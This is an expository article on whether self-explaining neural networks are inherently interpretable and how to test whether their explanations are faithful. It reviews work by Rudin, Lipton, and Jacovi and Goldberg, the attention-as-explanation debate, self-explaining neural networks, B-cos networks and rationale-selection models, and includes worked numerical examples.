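# Whether Self-Explaining Neural Models Are Inherently Interpretable, and How to Verify That an Explanation Is the True Basis of a Prediction

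## What the claim of inherent interpretability says and why it needs checking

Self-explaining neural models are neural networks that output an explanation with each prediction. One such model might classify a film review as favourable and mark the words that decided the classification. Another might name the species of a bird in a photograph and display training photographs of birds with similar feathers. Most explanations of neural networks are post-hoc, which means that a developer trains a network that isn't designed to explain itself and later applies a separate method to work out what its predictions depend on. Designers of self-explaining models often call them inherently interpretable, meaning that the design guarantees that the explanations show how the model reaches its predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists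 "ante-hoc" and "explainable-by-design" as other names for this property.

Such a guarantee would be worth having, because an explanation can convince people and still be wrong. Suppose a network reads a chest X-ray and reports a high probability of pneumonia. One explanation is that it responded to a cloudy patch low in the left lung. Another is that it responded to the word "portable", printed on the image to show what kind of machine took it. A doctor would accept the first explanation and be baffled by the second. I made up the patch for this example, but Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recounts how a medical team found its own network picking up on the word "portable". The word could well carry information about illness, for instance if staff take portable machines to patients who are too sick to leave their beds.

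Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model's prediction was based on. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. If a network relied on the printed word, an explanation that points to the lung patch is plausible but unfaithful, while one that points to the word is faithful but implausible. A faithful explanation of a bad prediction will often look absurd, which is much of why it is useful for finding faults.

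### The case for models that are interpretable by design

Rudin first argues that post-hoc explanations are unavoidably flawed. The common kind she criticizes is a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the two must differ in some cases. An explanation model that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has reason to doubt the explanation in every case.

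Two models can make the same predictions from different features, so matching a model's predictions is not enough to explain them. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Since both features are correlated with race in the data, a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, but it would "explain" them by a feature the original did not use. Rudin thinks something close to this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool widely used in American courts. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but its outputs may only be correlated with race.

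Her alternative is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. One of her examples is a scoring system for the risk of arrest within three years of release. It has five yes-or-no items. Four of them add a point each, and being 40 or older at release subtracts a point. A person released at 22 with no prior arrests has a score of 1, and one earlier arrest for breaking a local ordinance would raise it to 2. A printed scale turns the total into a probability, so anyone can check the result by hand. A score of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, 0 means 26.9%, 1 means 50.0%, 2 means 73.1%, 3 means 88.1% and 4 means 95.3%.

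The scale also illustrates two quantities that nearly every test of an explanation measures. A classifier first computes a score, which may be any real number, and then converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. On Rudin's scale the conversion for a score $s$ is $1/(1+e^{-(s-1)})$. A neural network that chooses among several classes normally computes one score $s_k$ for each class $k$ and assigns that class the probability

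$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where the sum runs over all the classes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equal changes in score do not make equal changes in probability. One extra point adds 23 percentage points in the middle of Rudin's scale and only 7 at the top, so a word can matter a good deal to the score of a very confident model while its removal hardly moves the probability.

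Rudin argues that simple models often predict almost as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, contrary to the usual objection that they are less accurate. Her example is a list of three if-then rules whose error rates on records from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS, which has 130 or more factors. For images, she offers a neural network that compares parts of a picture with stored prototypes, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and classifies the picture by the weighted sum of the similarities. She writes that these comparisons "are the actual computations of the model".

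The argument is harder to support for the prototype network than for the scoring system. The scoring system explains itself well because the explanation includes the whole model. The prototype network adds a readable layer to the end of a deep network, but all the processing that decides which image parts count as similar happens before that layer. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that in many models called inherently interpretable, the interpretable constraint applies to only one component and the remaining layers are as opaque as those of any other network. Rudin's own objection to post-hoc explanations then applies to these models too, because an explanation much shorter than the computation leaves something out, whether a separate method or the model itself produced it.

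### What a transparent model would be

Lipton (2016) found in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that designers mean several things by "interpretable", and how much a design guarantees depends on which meaning they intend. He distinguishes three senses in which people call a model transparent.

To meet Lipton's strictest definition of transparency, which he calls simulatability, a person must be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Rudin's scoring system meets this definition. Linear models, rule lists and decision trees do not always meet it, since a person could not work through a linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep tree in a reasonable time. Lipton allows that a compact neural network might be more transparent than such a model. Simulatability has since also come to mean how well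 an observer who has the explanation can predict what the model does on other inputs. From here on, the word has this second meaning.

Decomposability requires only that each part of the model (each input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive meaning. A node in a decision tree, for example, might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warns that these meanings can be unreliable. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The input has the same label either way, so a reader who saw only one version of the model could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

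The remaining sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the procedure that trains the model. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but no comparable proof exists for deep networks. Such a proof gives assurance about training but does little to explain a given prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three terms, but it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean instead that a model's mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny.

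A self-explaining neural network is usually far too large to step through, and its training is as poorly understood as that of other networks. Its designers can therefore claim only decomposability, and generally only at the layer or output where the explanation appears. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) built such a network by starting with a linear classifier and making it more complex in stages. They wanted its explanations to be explicit, faithful and stable, and added terms to the training objective to enforce faithfulness and stability. Training for faithfulness would have been unnecessary if the architecture alone had guaranteed it.

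### A claim until someone proves it

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper that most later work on the subject cites, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) answer Rudin directly. They argue that inherent interpretability is a claim nobody should rely on until someone has verified it, and that the explanations of such a model must pass the same tests as post-hoc explanations. Their evidence was attention, a mechanism whose weights many researchers had read as built-in explanations until experiments in 2019 put that reading in doubt. Their argument leaves open the possibility that some designs will pass. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, make the same distinction by calling a model "explainable" if it allows for explanation and "explained" only once it has a verified one. They also report that the field still has no consistent test for whether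 a model is explainable.

Most of the practical advice in Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is about what must not count as verification. They rule out human judgement of how good an explanation is. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They can only report whether it sounds right, which is plausibility. A panel of radiologists shown the two explanations of the pneumonia prediction would choose the lung patch. People can still take part in the experiment in other ways. In one procedure that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, participants see the input and the explanation and try to guess the model's output. Their guesses are checked against the actual output, and they are not asked for their opinion of the explanation.

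They exclude gold labels, the correct answers supplied by human annotators, for much the same reason. A model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes, and a score that rewards agreement with annotators measures whether the explanation matches what the model should have done. If a radiologist had outlined the diseased tissue, the explanation based on the lung patch would score well and the one based on the printed word would score zero, even though only the second describes how the network made its prediction.

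User performance is a less obvious exclusion, but an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the system more when it is right. With only two possible answers, a user who worked out the pattern could always be correct by accepting predictions with highlighted words and reversing those with highlighted punctuation. Yet by construction, the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. No real system can identify its errors this exactly, but any correlation between how plausible the explanations look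 and how often the model is right will improve users' decisions to some degree.

Faithfulness matters even when an explanation is useful without it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning, a belief that has legal consequences. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because one that looks wrong would at least put the judge on guard. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) adds that such an explanation might hide biased or arbitrary patterns in court behind an appearance of principled reasoning. Lipton had noticed a similar problem with human explanations in college admissions, where decisions that officials credit to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise discrimination.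 He also feared that developers who tune explanations to satisfy their audience would produce misleading ones, intentionally or not.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Once people's opinions are excluded, a test has to compare the explanation with something the model does. This is hard because no one can directly observe a network's "reasoning". Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the existing tests and found that each relies on one of three assumptions to make the comparison. They stated these assumptions explicitly so that others could dispute them, and did not claim that they were true.

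The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions exactly when they reason in the same way. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions is unfaithful. The assumption is also the basis for judging an explanation model by how often it agrees with the original. But it does not hold for programs in general. Rudin's scoring system has five yes-or-no items, so a table with at most 32 rows could list its answer for every possible person. The table would always agree with the scoring system, even though one looks up an entry and the other adds points. Rudin's race example shows the same problem when agreement is imperfect. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises a further difficulty for large language models, which is that the same model can answer the same input differently from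 one run to the next, so even one model's predictions are not fixed.

The next assumption, called the prediction assumption, is that on similar inputs a model makes similar decisions exactly when its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two nearly identical cases with the same outcome. Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrest is a difficult case for this test. Its first rule predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, and its second predicts arrest for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. If two men each have three prior offences and are aged 20 and 21, the list predicts arrest for both, but by different rules. A perfectly faithful explanation names the rule that applied, so it changes between the two men and fails the test, while a method that attributed both predictions to youth and past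 offences would pass.

It is also unclear what makes inputs similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma, a change no human reader would notice, can change a language model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves think the prediction assumption is better suited to disproof than to proof, because a proof would require checking an enormous number of similar inputs, perhaps all of them.

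The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Tests that delete the supposedly important words and check how the prediction changes, such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, rely on this assumption. Language often violates it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) gives the example of a model that assigns four stars out of five to the sentence "The movie was very good". An explanation might credit "good" with three of the stars and "very" with one. But if "bad" replaces "good", "very" should lower the rating, so its contribution depends on the word it modifies. Likewise, in the first rule of Rudin's rule list, being male and being under 21 matter only in combination. Jacovi and Goldberg say in a footnote that the linearity assumption has come under justified scrutiny and that they do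 not necessarily endorse it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and call deletion tests unsuitable for language models, because a model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still predict a sentiment after every word that carries sentiment has been removed. They acknowledge that this observation can also support deletion tests. If an explanation attributes a prediction to certain words and the prediction survives their removal, one natural conclusion is that the explanation was false and the test correctly detected this. The stronger part of their objection is that deleting words can cause behaviour that the intact text would not, such as a refusal to answer, and the result then reveals little about the original prediction.

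The tests can still be useful, but a test can fail because either the explanation or the assumption is wrong. Any result is therefore only as strong as the case that the assumption holds for that particular model and task.

### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

Researchers had mostly used these tests to decide whether an explanation method was faithful, yes or no. The answer was nearly always no, because someone would construct an input on which the method went wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue as long as the question stayed the same. They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. There are fewer possible explanations than ways for the model to reach a decision, so at least one explanation must cover several of those ways. They conclude that explanation and reasoning will differ on some inputs, and they call strictly faithful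 interpretation a "unicorn". The argument does not quite prove this, because a short explanation can be true of two different processes and merely incomplete about both. But the prediction is sound for deep networks, which behave so irregularly that a determined critic can find a counterexample to almost any method.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation method is, and for which tasks and inputs. A method may be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but too unreliable for question answering. It may also be reliable in one region of the input space, or even on a single input, but not elsewhere. Rudin objects that when an explanation is right 90% of the time, users can't tell the good cases from the bad. An average score doesn't solve this problem, but a grade for a particular input, or for inputs like it, would help. Such a grade is much harder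 to obtain, and Jacovi and Goldberg left its exact form as a challenge to the field.

The field has not yet met this challenge. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, find that current criteria can conflict on whether the same explanation is faithful, and they trace the conflict to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open validation problem, since each proxy relies on its own assumptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which adopts the graded view, argues that a check must be able to refute an explanation, because otherwise it will approve any explanation.

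On the graded view of faithfulness, calling a self-explaining model "inherently interpretable" means claiming that its explanations are faithful to a particular degree, on particular inputs, and about a particular part of the computation. Some recent designers accept this. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states conditions for the term and limits the guarantee to specified questions about the model.

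Self-explaining models give explanations in four forms, and the form determines what can be evaluated. Some models attach a weight to each part of the input, like the three stars for "good" and one for "very". Others select part of the input and predict from that part alone, so the explanation is that part, such as the pair of words. A third group predicts from concepts with human names, or from prototypes such as the sparrow's head. The rest write their explanation as text.

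## Explanations made of weights

The simplest explanation a model can output is a weight for each part of its input, with a larger weight meaning that the part mattered more. A self-explaining model uses these weights to compute its prediction, so they look more trustworthy than post-hoc ones. Yet a network can often reach the same output with very different weights, and even weights that account for the output exactly can be misleading about what would happen if an input changed. Researchers first debated this about attention, the mechanism that Jacovi and Goldberg used as their evidence.

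### The dispute over attention

Attention lets a network draw on some parts of its input more than on others. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined it mainly in models that read a text with a recurrent network. The recurrent network goes through the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for the word at each position $t$. The attention component then gives every position a score and converts the scores into weights $\alpha_t$, using the formula that turns class scores into probabilities, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The model averages the vectors with these weights and multiplies the average by its output parameters $u$. For a model with two classes, the score is

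$$s = u \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(u \cdot h_t).$$

Developers often draw the weights $\alpha_t$ as a heat map over the text and present the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction. This can mislead because the heat map shows only $\alpha_t$, while each position adds the product of $\alpha_t$ and $u \cdot h_t$ to the score. Suppose the recurrent network has spread the sentiment of a review so evenly that $u \cdot h_t$ is 4 at every position. The score is then 4 whatever the weights are. The vector at one word also carries information from the words around it, so a large weight on "was" might reflect information from "waste" a few positions away.

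Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights were faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They ranked the words of each text by attention and again by gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the input for that word changes slightly. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of sorting newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word on its own, the average rose to about 0.65 on both tasks, so mixing information across words probably causes much of the disagreement.

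For the other check, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and its vectors $h_t$ fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, for sets that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. The model gave one hostile film review a probability of 0.01 of being positive and put most of its attention on "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the same review's weights changed the output by a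 median of 0.006.

The main exception was a model that detects diabetes from hospital notes. When it predicted diabetes, shifting the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes are near-certain signs of the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also cautioned that the attention component might never produce the weights their method found, and that a prediction might have more than one valid explanation.

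Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, based their reply on both reservations. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights for each text separately, rather than training a model to produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search can adjust 179 weights while preserving only one output, and with that much freedom it is bound to succeed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the original one false. They found the results on agreement with other measures convincing.

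They then ran their own experiments on the two-class tasks. They first made the model weight all positions equally. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They dropped both tasks, because it is unsurprising that attention weights can be changed freely in a model that barely needs attention. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

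Their most demanding experiment was to train a whole second model, the adversary, to give the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. Its training objective for each text was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

The first term is the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, the second measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets the balance between them. One such model, an IMDB adversary, had an F1 score of 0.906. Its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by an average of 0.014, while its attention weights diverged by an average of 0.405. That divergence is large but well below what the text-by-text search had suggested was possible.

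Wiegreffe and Pinter finally tested whether the weights identify informative words. They built a simple model that processes each word in isolation and combines the words using weights taken from elsewhere. The table gives F1 scores. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews, and the anemia task is to distinguish chronic from acute anemia in hospital notes.

| Task | Original model | Original model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
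|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple model did much better with the original's weights than with the adversary's on every task except anemia, where the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain real information about which words matter. This seems right, although the experiment tests only whether those words are useful to a different model, not whether the original relied on them.

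The same results are evidence against treating attention as a built-in explanation. The IMDB adversary's own F1 score in this test was 0.905, as good as the original's, yet using its attention weights as a guide gave worse results than using no guide. So two networks with the same architecture can predict equally well while attention marks informative words in only one of them. That difference must come from training, but for attention to be inherently interpretable, its informativeness would have to come from the design.

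The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative attention weights exist and warned researchers against treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. They held that attention may still be a plausible explanation, and that whether it counts as an explanation depends on whether someone wants faithfulness or plausibility.

Later work has not overturned this. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that the trained adversary makes alternative attention weights look rarer than they are. An adversary that must copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions will tend to learn the same patterns, and so similar attention. This may be relevant to *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), which reports that the method failed to produce different weights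 on question answering and inference tasks. The failure could mean that attention is more constrained on those tasks or only that the search was too weak. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

Attention weights are still used as explanations, but with more checking. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a court case as a partial explanation and tests it by removing the sentences with the most attention. For transformers, the networks behind current language models, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two standard replacements for raw attention. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace influence back to the input. It still ignores what each position contributes once the model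 attends to it, the term $u \cdot h_t$ in the formula above. Relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through every component and divides it among the inputs, keeping the total the same at each layer. Attention seemed to lack such an exact total, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already built a network that uses one.

### A network in the shape of a linear model

In a linear model, the output is the sum of each input times a fixed coefficient, so anyone can read off what each input contributed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola kept the sum but let the coefficients change with the input:

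$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x).$$

Here $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present in the input $x$, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the concept's coefficient, which a neural network computes separately for each input. The explanation is the list of concepts with their coefficients. For tabular data, the concepts can be the input features themselves, so that $h(x) = x$. For images, the model learns the concepts with an encoder. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train this encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs the image from the concepts, so that the concepts retain the relevant information. A sparsity term pushes the model to describe each image with few, non-overlapping concepts. The handful of training images that activate a concept most strongly are meant to show people what it stands for. The discussion of concepts considers whether people can rely on these examples.

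They admit that without further constraints this model is no more interpretable than any deep network, because a large enough network for $\theta$ can compute almost anything. They therefore define a self-explaining model by five properties. In the general definition, a function $g$ combines the products $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$. The usual choice of $g$ is the plain sum above.

- P1: $g$ is monotone and additively separable, so the products do not interact.
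- P2: increasing any product never lowers the output.
- P3: $\theta$ is locally difference-bounded by $h$. For every input $x_0$ there are a distance $\delta > 0$ and a constant $L$ such that, for all $x$ within $\delta$ of $x_0$, $\|\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\| \le L\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|$.
- P4: each $h_i(x)$ is an interpretable representation of the input.
- P5: the number of concepts $k$ is small.

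P3 is meant to keep the coefficients steady, but it is much weaker than it looks. When $h(x) = x$, it only requires $\theta$ to be locally Lipschitz, meaning its rate of change is bounded near each input. Networks made of the usual components already satisfy this. The bound can be arbitrarily large and can differ between inputs, so P3 rules out jumps in the coefficients but allows very steep changes.

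A made-up example shows that an explanation can satisfy all five properties and still misstate how the output depends on an input. Suppose a model computes $F = x_1 + 3x_2$, so that the input $(1, 2)$ gives $F = 7$. The obvious coefficients are $(1, 3)$, which give contributions of 1 and 6. Another network could compute the same $F$ with $\theta = (F/x_1,\ 0)$, which at this input gives coefficients of $(7, 0)$ and contributions of 7 and 0. Both explanations add up exactly to the output, and both satisfy all five properties as long as $x_1$ stays away from zero. But changing $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output from 7 to 1. The first explanation correctly implies this drop of 6, while the second implies no change.

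The rival goes wrong because $x_2$ still affects the output, but does so through the coefficient of $x_1$, where the explanation gives it no credit. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discourage this with a penalty that they add to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\mathsf T} J_h(x)\big\|.$$

The gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each input, and $J_h(x)$ gives the rates at which the concepts change. If the coefficients $\theta(x)$ were constant, $\nabla_x f(x)$ would equal $\theta(x)^\top J_h(x)$. For a plain sum $f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)h_i(x)$, the two differ by $\sum_i h_i(x)\nabla\theta_i(x)$, by the product rule. This difference is the influence that inputs have through the coefficients.

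In the example, $J_h$ is the identity matrix and the gradient is $(1, 3)$, so the penalty for the coefficients $(1, 3)$ is 0. For the rival coefficients $(7, 0)$, the difference is $(1, 3) - (7, 0) = (-6, 3)$, and the penalty is $\sqrt{45}$, or about 6.7. The guarantee therefore depends on the size of $L$ and of the penalty, and very little on the architecture. Training balances the penalty against accuracy using a weight that the developer chooses, so the penalty may not reach 0.

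Even when the penalty is 0, the coefficients describe only how the output responds to small changes in the input. For example, suppose a model outputs the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. At $(1, 2)$, the coefficients $(0, 1)$ match the gradient exactly and attribute the whole output of 2 to $x_2$. But setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output only to 1, because the model then outputs $x_1$.

### Whether the experiments could have failed

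To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed features, measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlated these drops with the coefficients. They ran this test on several public datasets, comparing their model with two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP. They also ran it on handwritten digits, using learnt concepts.

A learnt concept is hard to remove from an image, so they emulated the removal by setting the concept's coefficient $\theta_i$ to zero, which they consider more reliable than blanking out pixels. But in a plain sum, zeroing $\theta_i$ lowers the score by exactly $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$, whatever the coefficients are. The rival explanation in the example would therefore pass perfectly. Zeroing its coefficient for $x_1$ lowers the output by 7, which matches the contribution it assigns to $x_1$, and zeroing its coefficient for $x_2$ changes nothing.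 The correlation can still fall below 1, since it compares coefficients with probabilities and leaves out $h_i$, but that kind of shortfall would not be evidence about faithfulness. A test that could reject the rival has to change the input itself and recompute the coefficients.

The stability experiment is better evidence. For each input, they searched nearby for the point where the explanation changed most relative to the change in the concepts. Their model was consistently and substantially more stable than the post-hoc methods. They could use gradients to find their model's worst cases, but were limited to 40 trials per search for LIME and 200 for the other methods, so the comparison if anything put their model at a disadvantage. When they trained the same architecture without the penalty, small changes to a digit produced highly variable and sometimes contradictory explanations.

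Stability is evidence for the explanation here because the terms that the coefficients weight must also add up to the output. Without that constraint, stability would prove little, since an explanation can be stable and wrong. With it, if the coefficients hardly change in a neighbourhood, the model must behave there almost like a linear model with those coefficients. This supports the explanations at the level of $h$, where the penalty operates.

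The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on the digits, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the highest strength tested. On data labelled with COMPAS risk scores, the model reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for a simple logistic model. The explanation gives the coefficients $\theta$ but does not show how the model computes them. In every experiment with learnt concepts, the network that computes $\theta$ was larger than the one that computes the concepts, so most of the model's capacity is in this unexplained step.

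### Networks that are exactly linear at each input

Ji and colleagues group attention with the model of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in a family of models that predict by summing features, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. These models differ in how they constrain the coefficients, and some use architecture alone. The most active recent work of this kind uses dynamically linear networks, which compute $f(x) = W(x)\,x$, where $W(x)$ is a matrix that the network recomputes for every input.

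An ordinary network comes close to this form but also has bias terms, constants that it adds at each layer, and no input can take credit for those. B-cos networks remove the biases. They also replace the usual linear unit with

$$\hat{w}^{\mathsf T}x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is a weight vector of length 1 and $\cos(x, \hat{w})$ measures how closely the input points in the same direction. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary linear unit. With $B = 2$, an input of length 1 produces an output of 0.81 if the cosine is 0.9, but only 0.25 if the cosine is 0.5. Training therefore pushes the weights to line up with the patterns that matter for the task. The matrices of successive layers multiply into a single $W(x)$, and the contributions of the inputs add up exactly to the output. According to *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), the lack of a bias makes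 this summary complete.

Completeness is easy to achieve, even in models that were not designed to explain themselves. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtained an almost exact sum of the same kind from ordinary language models with up to 70 billion parameters. He froze every nonlinear factor, including the attention weights, at its value for the given text. This left a linear function of the input that reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. This function holds only for that exact text and fails even for close neighbours. If any large language model has an exact sum, having one does not show that a model is interpretable.

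Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, concede that ordinary networks allow a similar rewriting, but argue that the coefficients of a B-cos network carry real meaning because a unit responds strongly only when its weights align with its input. This alignment does not remove the problem in the two-coefficient example. Suppose a B-cos unit with $B = 2$ and weights $(1, 0)$ receives the input $(3, 4)$. The input has length 5, so the cosine is 0.6 and the output is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. The explanation assigns all of the 1.8 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. But setting $x_2$ to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so the second input was reducing the output by 1.2 through the coefficient of the first. Only experiments can show how often this matters in a trained network.

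The most informative tests so far are in *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which converted BERT, a small language model, into a B-cos network and trained it to classify texts. The tests masked the words that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the predicted probability fell, averaging over masks of 10% to 90% of the words. An explanation can fail this test because masking changes the input, unlike zeroing a coefficient. Across three datasets, the falls were on average 14.6 percentage points larger for the B-cos explanations than for the best post-hoc methods on ordinary BERT.

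That comparison also changes the model, and a model whose predictions collapse easily would score well on it. It is fairer to compare B-cos explanations with post-hoc explanations of the same B-cos model. The B-cos explanations still led the best rival on all three datasets, by about 6 points on news topics, 5 on film reviews and 15 on hate speech, though the lead was smaller than before on two of them. Another test joined texts from different classes and checked whether the positive contributions to each class came from the text of that class. The B-cos explanations scored highest on two datasets and slightly below a post-hoc method on film reviews, with 70.3% against 71.3%.

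It is less clear that the improvement comes from alignment. On the hate speech data, setting $B$ to 1 lowered the masking score by only 2.5 points, while going back to the usual training loss lowered it by more than 10. On the test with joined texts, setting $B$ to 1 had a larger effect, lowering the score by about 7 points. Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy on the film reviews fell by 4.2 points. With a larger $B$, the model relied more on misleading cues. At $B = 2.5$, it classed 73.5% of texts containing the word "black" as hateful, against 52.9% for ordinary BERT and 49.0% in the true labels. An explanation that exposes such a bias is useful, but here the design also made the bias worse.

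Groß and colleagues apply the same design to graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules. They compare the explanations with the atoms known to determine the label. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude such gold labels as evidence of faithfulness, but the comparison is more informative than usual on one dataset, whose nine classes combine the type of halogen atom with its position on a ring. A model can tell all nine apart only by using both. Groß and colleagues report the best agreement among the methods they compared, with a small loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the explanations identify the right region of the molecule, but it doesn't show whether they divide the credit correctly within that region.

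Neural additive models, another branch of the family that Ji and colleagues describe, close the loophole by design. Each feature passes through its own small network, and the output is the sum $\sum_i f_i(x_i)$. Each term can depend only on its own feature, which rules out the rival coefficient $F/x_1$ because it depends on $x_2$. When one feature changes, the output changes by exactly the change in that feature's term. However, such a model cannot represent interactions between features, so it would have to give "very" the same effect in "very good" as in "very bad".

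## Explanations that select part of the input

A selection model can treat "very good" as a single piece of evidence. It consists of two networks that work in sequence. The extractor $e$ receives the whole input $x$ and picks a part of it, called the rationale. The classifier $g$ receives only the rationale and makes the prediction, so the model as a whole computes

$$f(x) = g(e(x)).$$

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed this design for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). Given the sentence "The movie was very good", an extractor might send only "very good" to the classifier, which would have to rate the film from those two words.

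Nobody needs to tell the extractor which words to pick. Developers usually train both networks together on examples that carry only the correct answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, describe the common objective, which in the notation used here is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log g_y(e(x)) - \lambda\,|e(x)|\big].$$

Here $g_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct answer $y$, $|e(x)|$ is the size of the rationale, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each selected word or pixel. Without that penalty, the extractor could pass the whole input to the classifier. Picking a word is a yes-or-no decision, which has no gradient, so developers either sample the extractor's choices at random and adjust their probabilities, or train with a smooth approximation of the choice.

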